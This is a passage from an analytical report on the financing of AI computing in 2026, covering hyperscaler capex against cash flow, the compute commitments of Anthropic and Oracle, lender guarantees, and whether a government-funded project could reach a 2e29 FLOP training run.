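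Competition is also pushing down the price of AI models, as Cahn expected it would for GPU rental. OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter partly because it cut prices aggressively. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Customers used so much more AI that both companies' revenue still rose by nearly half.

### Does the argument assume what it sets out to show?

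AI revenue has grown partly because models have improved, and models have improved partly because developers spent more on computing. You and Bye describe this as a feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing, which makes AI better still. Because of this loop, Epoch may seem to be assuming its conclusion if it uses future revenue to justify future spending.

Many growing businesses depend on a loop like this, but it can also run in reverse. If investors stopped paying for larger clusters, models might improve more slowly, which might reduce revenue growth. The revenue trend therefore isn't enough to rule out a loss of investor confidence, because it partly depends on that confidence.

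Strong revenue might also not lead to larger training runs. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if AI stops improving, as more people start to use existing models. Epoch's 2025 report says that if progress stalled, companies might spend less on training and concentrate on serving the models they already had, which could end the scaling trend. Companies could then earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without anyone attempting a 2e29 FLOP run.

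Epoch's best answer to the charge of circularity is that developers can check their revenue before each increase in spending. Revenue in 2026 was higher than Epoch's trend implied. But a data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have to order the next one before they know how well the models from the last one will sell. Epoch pointed out that spending plans already ran to 2028. Companies made those plans years before they could see the revenue. By November 2026, Anthropic had a revenue run-rate of $81 billion and had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

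## Who is paying for the computing in 2026

A company can build a data centre before it has any AI revenue by paying with cash from its other businesses, borrowing or selling new shares. Investors will also lend against the payments promised in a long customer contract. Spending can therefore exceed AI revenue for years, provided that investors expect the revenue to come.

### Following one dollar

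In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on computing, or about 58 cents of each dollar its customers paid. It rents most of that computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. If the data-centre owners charge only what the computing costs them, about 35 of the 58 cents pays for servers, based on Epoch AI's estimate that servers make up 60% of the total. The other 23 cents pays for buildings, electricity and other costs. Much of the 35 cents goes to chip makers.

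The data-centre owner pays the chip maker first and then needs years of rent to recover the cost.

Chip makers have therefore profited before anyone else. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated an average margin of 41% for makers of chips and equipment and -59% for companies selling AI models and applications. He concluded that the boom's profits are "currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*).

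That describes the developers better than the hyperscalers, which have paid for most of their chips with cash from advertising, online shopping and software. That cash comes from real customers, though many of them aren't buying AI.

### Capex overtakes cash flow

The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of Epoch's projection.

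Their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for capex, has grown much more slowly. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter, give or take a quarter.

In the third quarter, the four largest hyperscalers spent $25 billion more on capex than they generated in operating cash flow, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi. Their capex had more than doubled in a year, while their operating cash flow had risen by 10%. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, includes Oracle and reports $556.9 billion of capex against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow for the first nine months. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011.

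Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Alphabet's and Meta's turned negative well before Epoch's trend lines implied.

| Company | When Epoch's trends crossed | Free cash flow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed by June 2026 | Negative for the year to May |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters |
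| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion in the third quarter |

A single quarter's results can be misleading. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Alphabet's result included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking up on chip systems to sell.

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which Alphabet generally puts at six years for servers. If Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers, its profit falls by $1 billion a year for six years. All five companies were still profitable in June, but those yearly charges will continue whether or not the servers bring in any revenue.

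So far the hyperscalers have covered the gap easily. They cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, freeing far more than the $14 billion shortfall. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $12 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

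### Can they afford 2027 and 2028?

The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than its $220 billion for 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase on its $195 billion to $205 billion. Meta gave no figure for 2027 but said it would keep investing aggressively. Fitzgerald thinks these three and Microsoft will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

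Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts' forecasts of capex to 2030. The table compares them with operating cash flow, projected by scaling the first nine months of 2026 up to a full year and applying Epoch's 23% growth rate.

| Year | Operating cash flow on trend | Forecast capex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | $777 billion | -$50 billion |
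| 2027 | $890 billion | $1.1 trillion | -$210 billion |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | -$100 billion |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | $1.1 trillion | +$250 billion |

The shortfalls add up to about $360 billion. The hyperscalers could probably raise that much, since it is only 5% of the combined stock-market value of Microsoft and Alphabet in October.

In these forecasts, however, capex levels off after 2027. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2028, and that year's shortfall would be over $1.1 trillion. The hyperscalers can probably afford to keep spending at the 2027 level, but they can't keep up the recent growth rate for long unless AI brings in much more cash.

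### Slok's warning about 2028

Analysts expect the hyperscalers' free cash flow to start recovering in 2027 and rise sharply in 2028, according to the brokerage XTB. If the trend in the table continued, free cash flow would still be negative in 2028. Operating cash flow would have to grow by 29% a year just to match capex by 2028, so the analysts are assuming that AI will soon start to bring in cash faster.

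In *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, Slok (2026) considers what would happen if cash from AI arrived late. Falling AI prices and the growing use of Chinese models could each cause a delay, but the hyperscalers would still have to pay for capex and record depreciation on schedule. Slok expects that share prices would then fall and the hyperscalers would borrow more, with a risk of recession. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* makes a similar point about lenders, who are counting on operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. That would take almost six years at 23% annual growth.

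This view comes from a participant in the boom, since funds managed by Apollo are among its largest lenders.

Shareholders were already nervous in October. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported its results, even though revenue was higher than analysts expected. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chip maker Intel.

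Lenders also want slightly more interest. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* reports that the premium on hyperscalers' ten-year debt has risen to more than 0.9 percentage points, from a range of 0.4 to 0.75. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers will issue about $400 billion of debt in 2027. An extra half a point on that would cost $2 billion a year, which is trivial next to $1.1 trillion of capex, so higher interest rates would matter far less than a refusal to lend.

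### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle has the least room for error. It ended its 2026 financial year with nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had not yet begun. Its cash flow for the year was -$23.7 billion. Many of the data centres it is building are for OpenAI, which signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle in September 2025. That is six times OpenAI's current annualised revenue, and OpenAI is still losing money. The technology writer Ed Zitron, whom Rogelberg quotes, argues that Oracle's survival depends on OpenAI being able to pay.

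Computing was scarce in 2026, so Oracle might find other tenants for the data centres if OpenAI failed to pay. But OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell generally, and other tenants would then be hard to find. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long slump in investment.

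### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less.

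After the first year, the bills to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October, so it could not pay them if its revenue stopped growing. If computing continued to take 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to pay these bills. That is much less than its share price implied for 2030, but two and a half times the October figure.

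In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic had spent $433 million in 2023. Another year of fourfold growth would bring its spending to about $100 billion over the next 12 months, more than the $70.7 billion it has already contracted to spend. Those contracts alone imply growth of roughly 2.4-fold. Anthropic can add to them at short notice, but fourfold growth can't continue for long, because it would take the company's annual spending from $40 billion to $640 billion in two years.

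### Why lenders have been willing

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. As evidence, it cites a set of data centres and chips for Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

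The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that gains from TPU sales, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

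The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Part of the difference reflects the guaranteed lenders' right to be repaid first.

A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the computing to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

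These deals are good evidence that a developer can obtain far more computing than it could buy with its own money. A $200 billion cluster would cost about four times as much as the plan Anthropic announced, and Anthropic now earns about nine times as much as it did then.

The financing is weaker evidence about lenders' confidence in Anthropic itself, since Broadcom guarantees 87% of the debt for the chips. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same price per gigawatt, that could mean almost $700 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees. If a slump stopped developers paying, Broadcom would have to honour those guarantees while its chip sales were also suffering. The evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion, which covers only the near term.

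### How money could slow scaling without stopping it

Investors may want to see what one generation of computing earns before they pay for the next. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this would slow the growth of computing because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

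A $200 billion cluster is much smaller, so it should face a shorter delay. Epoch AI also acknowledged that builders can sometimes move faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument also assumes that investors wait for results, which they have not always done. OpenAI's computing budget was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made this forecast, but Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI had committed to roughly tripling it in 2026. Investors may become more cautious if a long contract such as Anthropic's goes badly.

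Leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's computing, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of that computing at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years.

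The two companies may reach 80% sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the companies would get there around early 2029.

After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require total capex to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Capex would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output, Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

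Training runs could keep growing even after developers' total computing stops growing. The largest run still takes only a small share of the world's computing, so a developer could use more of its own chips for its next run, leaving fewer for experiments and paying customers. Even if capital spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years.

### A payer that needs no revenue

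A government could build a cluster without expecting to earn the money back. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could train if it spent as large a share of its output on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Moon programme. That share was 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year.

One estimate of the project's computing assumes three years of spending, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their full speed would give about 1.2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, a little over half of the 2e29 that Epoch forecasts for 2030. A second estimate, which assumes the project takes over most of the country's AI chips, gives 3e29 FLOP.

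A project that started two years later would have better chips. If they kept improving by 30% a year, the same budget would buy about 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2029.

The three-year total is $732 billion, less than the hyperscalers' capex for 2026 alone, so a government would not need to spend more than the private sector already does. It could put that money into one training run, while companies need most of their chips to serve customers.

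Berg and Ho assume political support for the project and don't predict that it will happen. NASA's budget reached 0.8% of output only at its peak, and this project would need that much for three years in a row. Buying so many chips would also push up their price. If a conflict over Taiwan persuaded the government to act, the same conflict could cut off the supply of chips.
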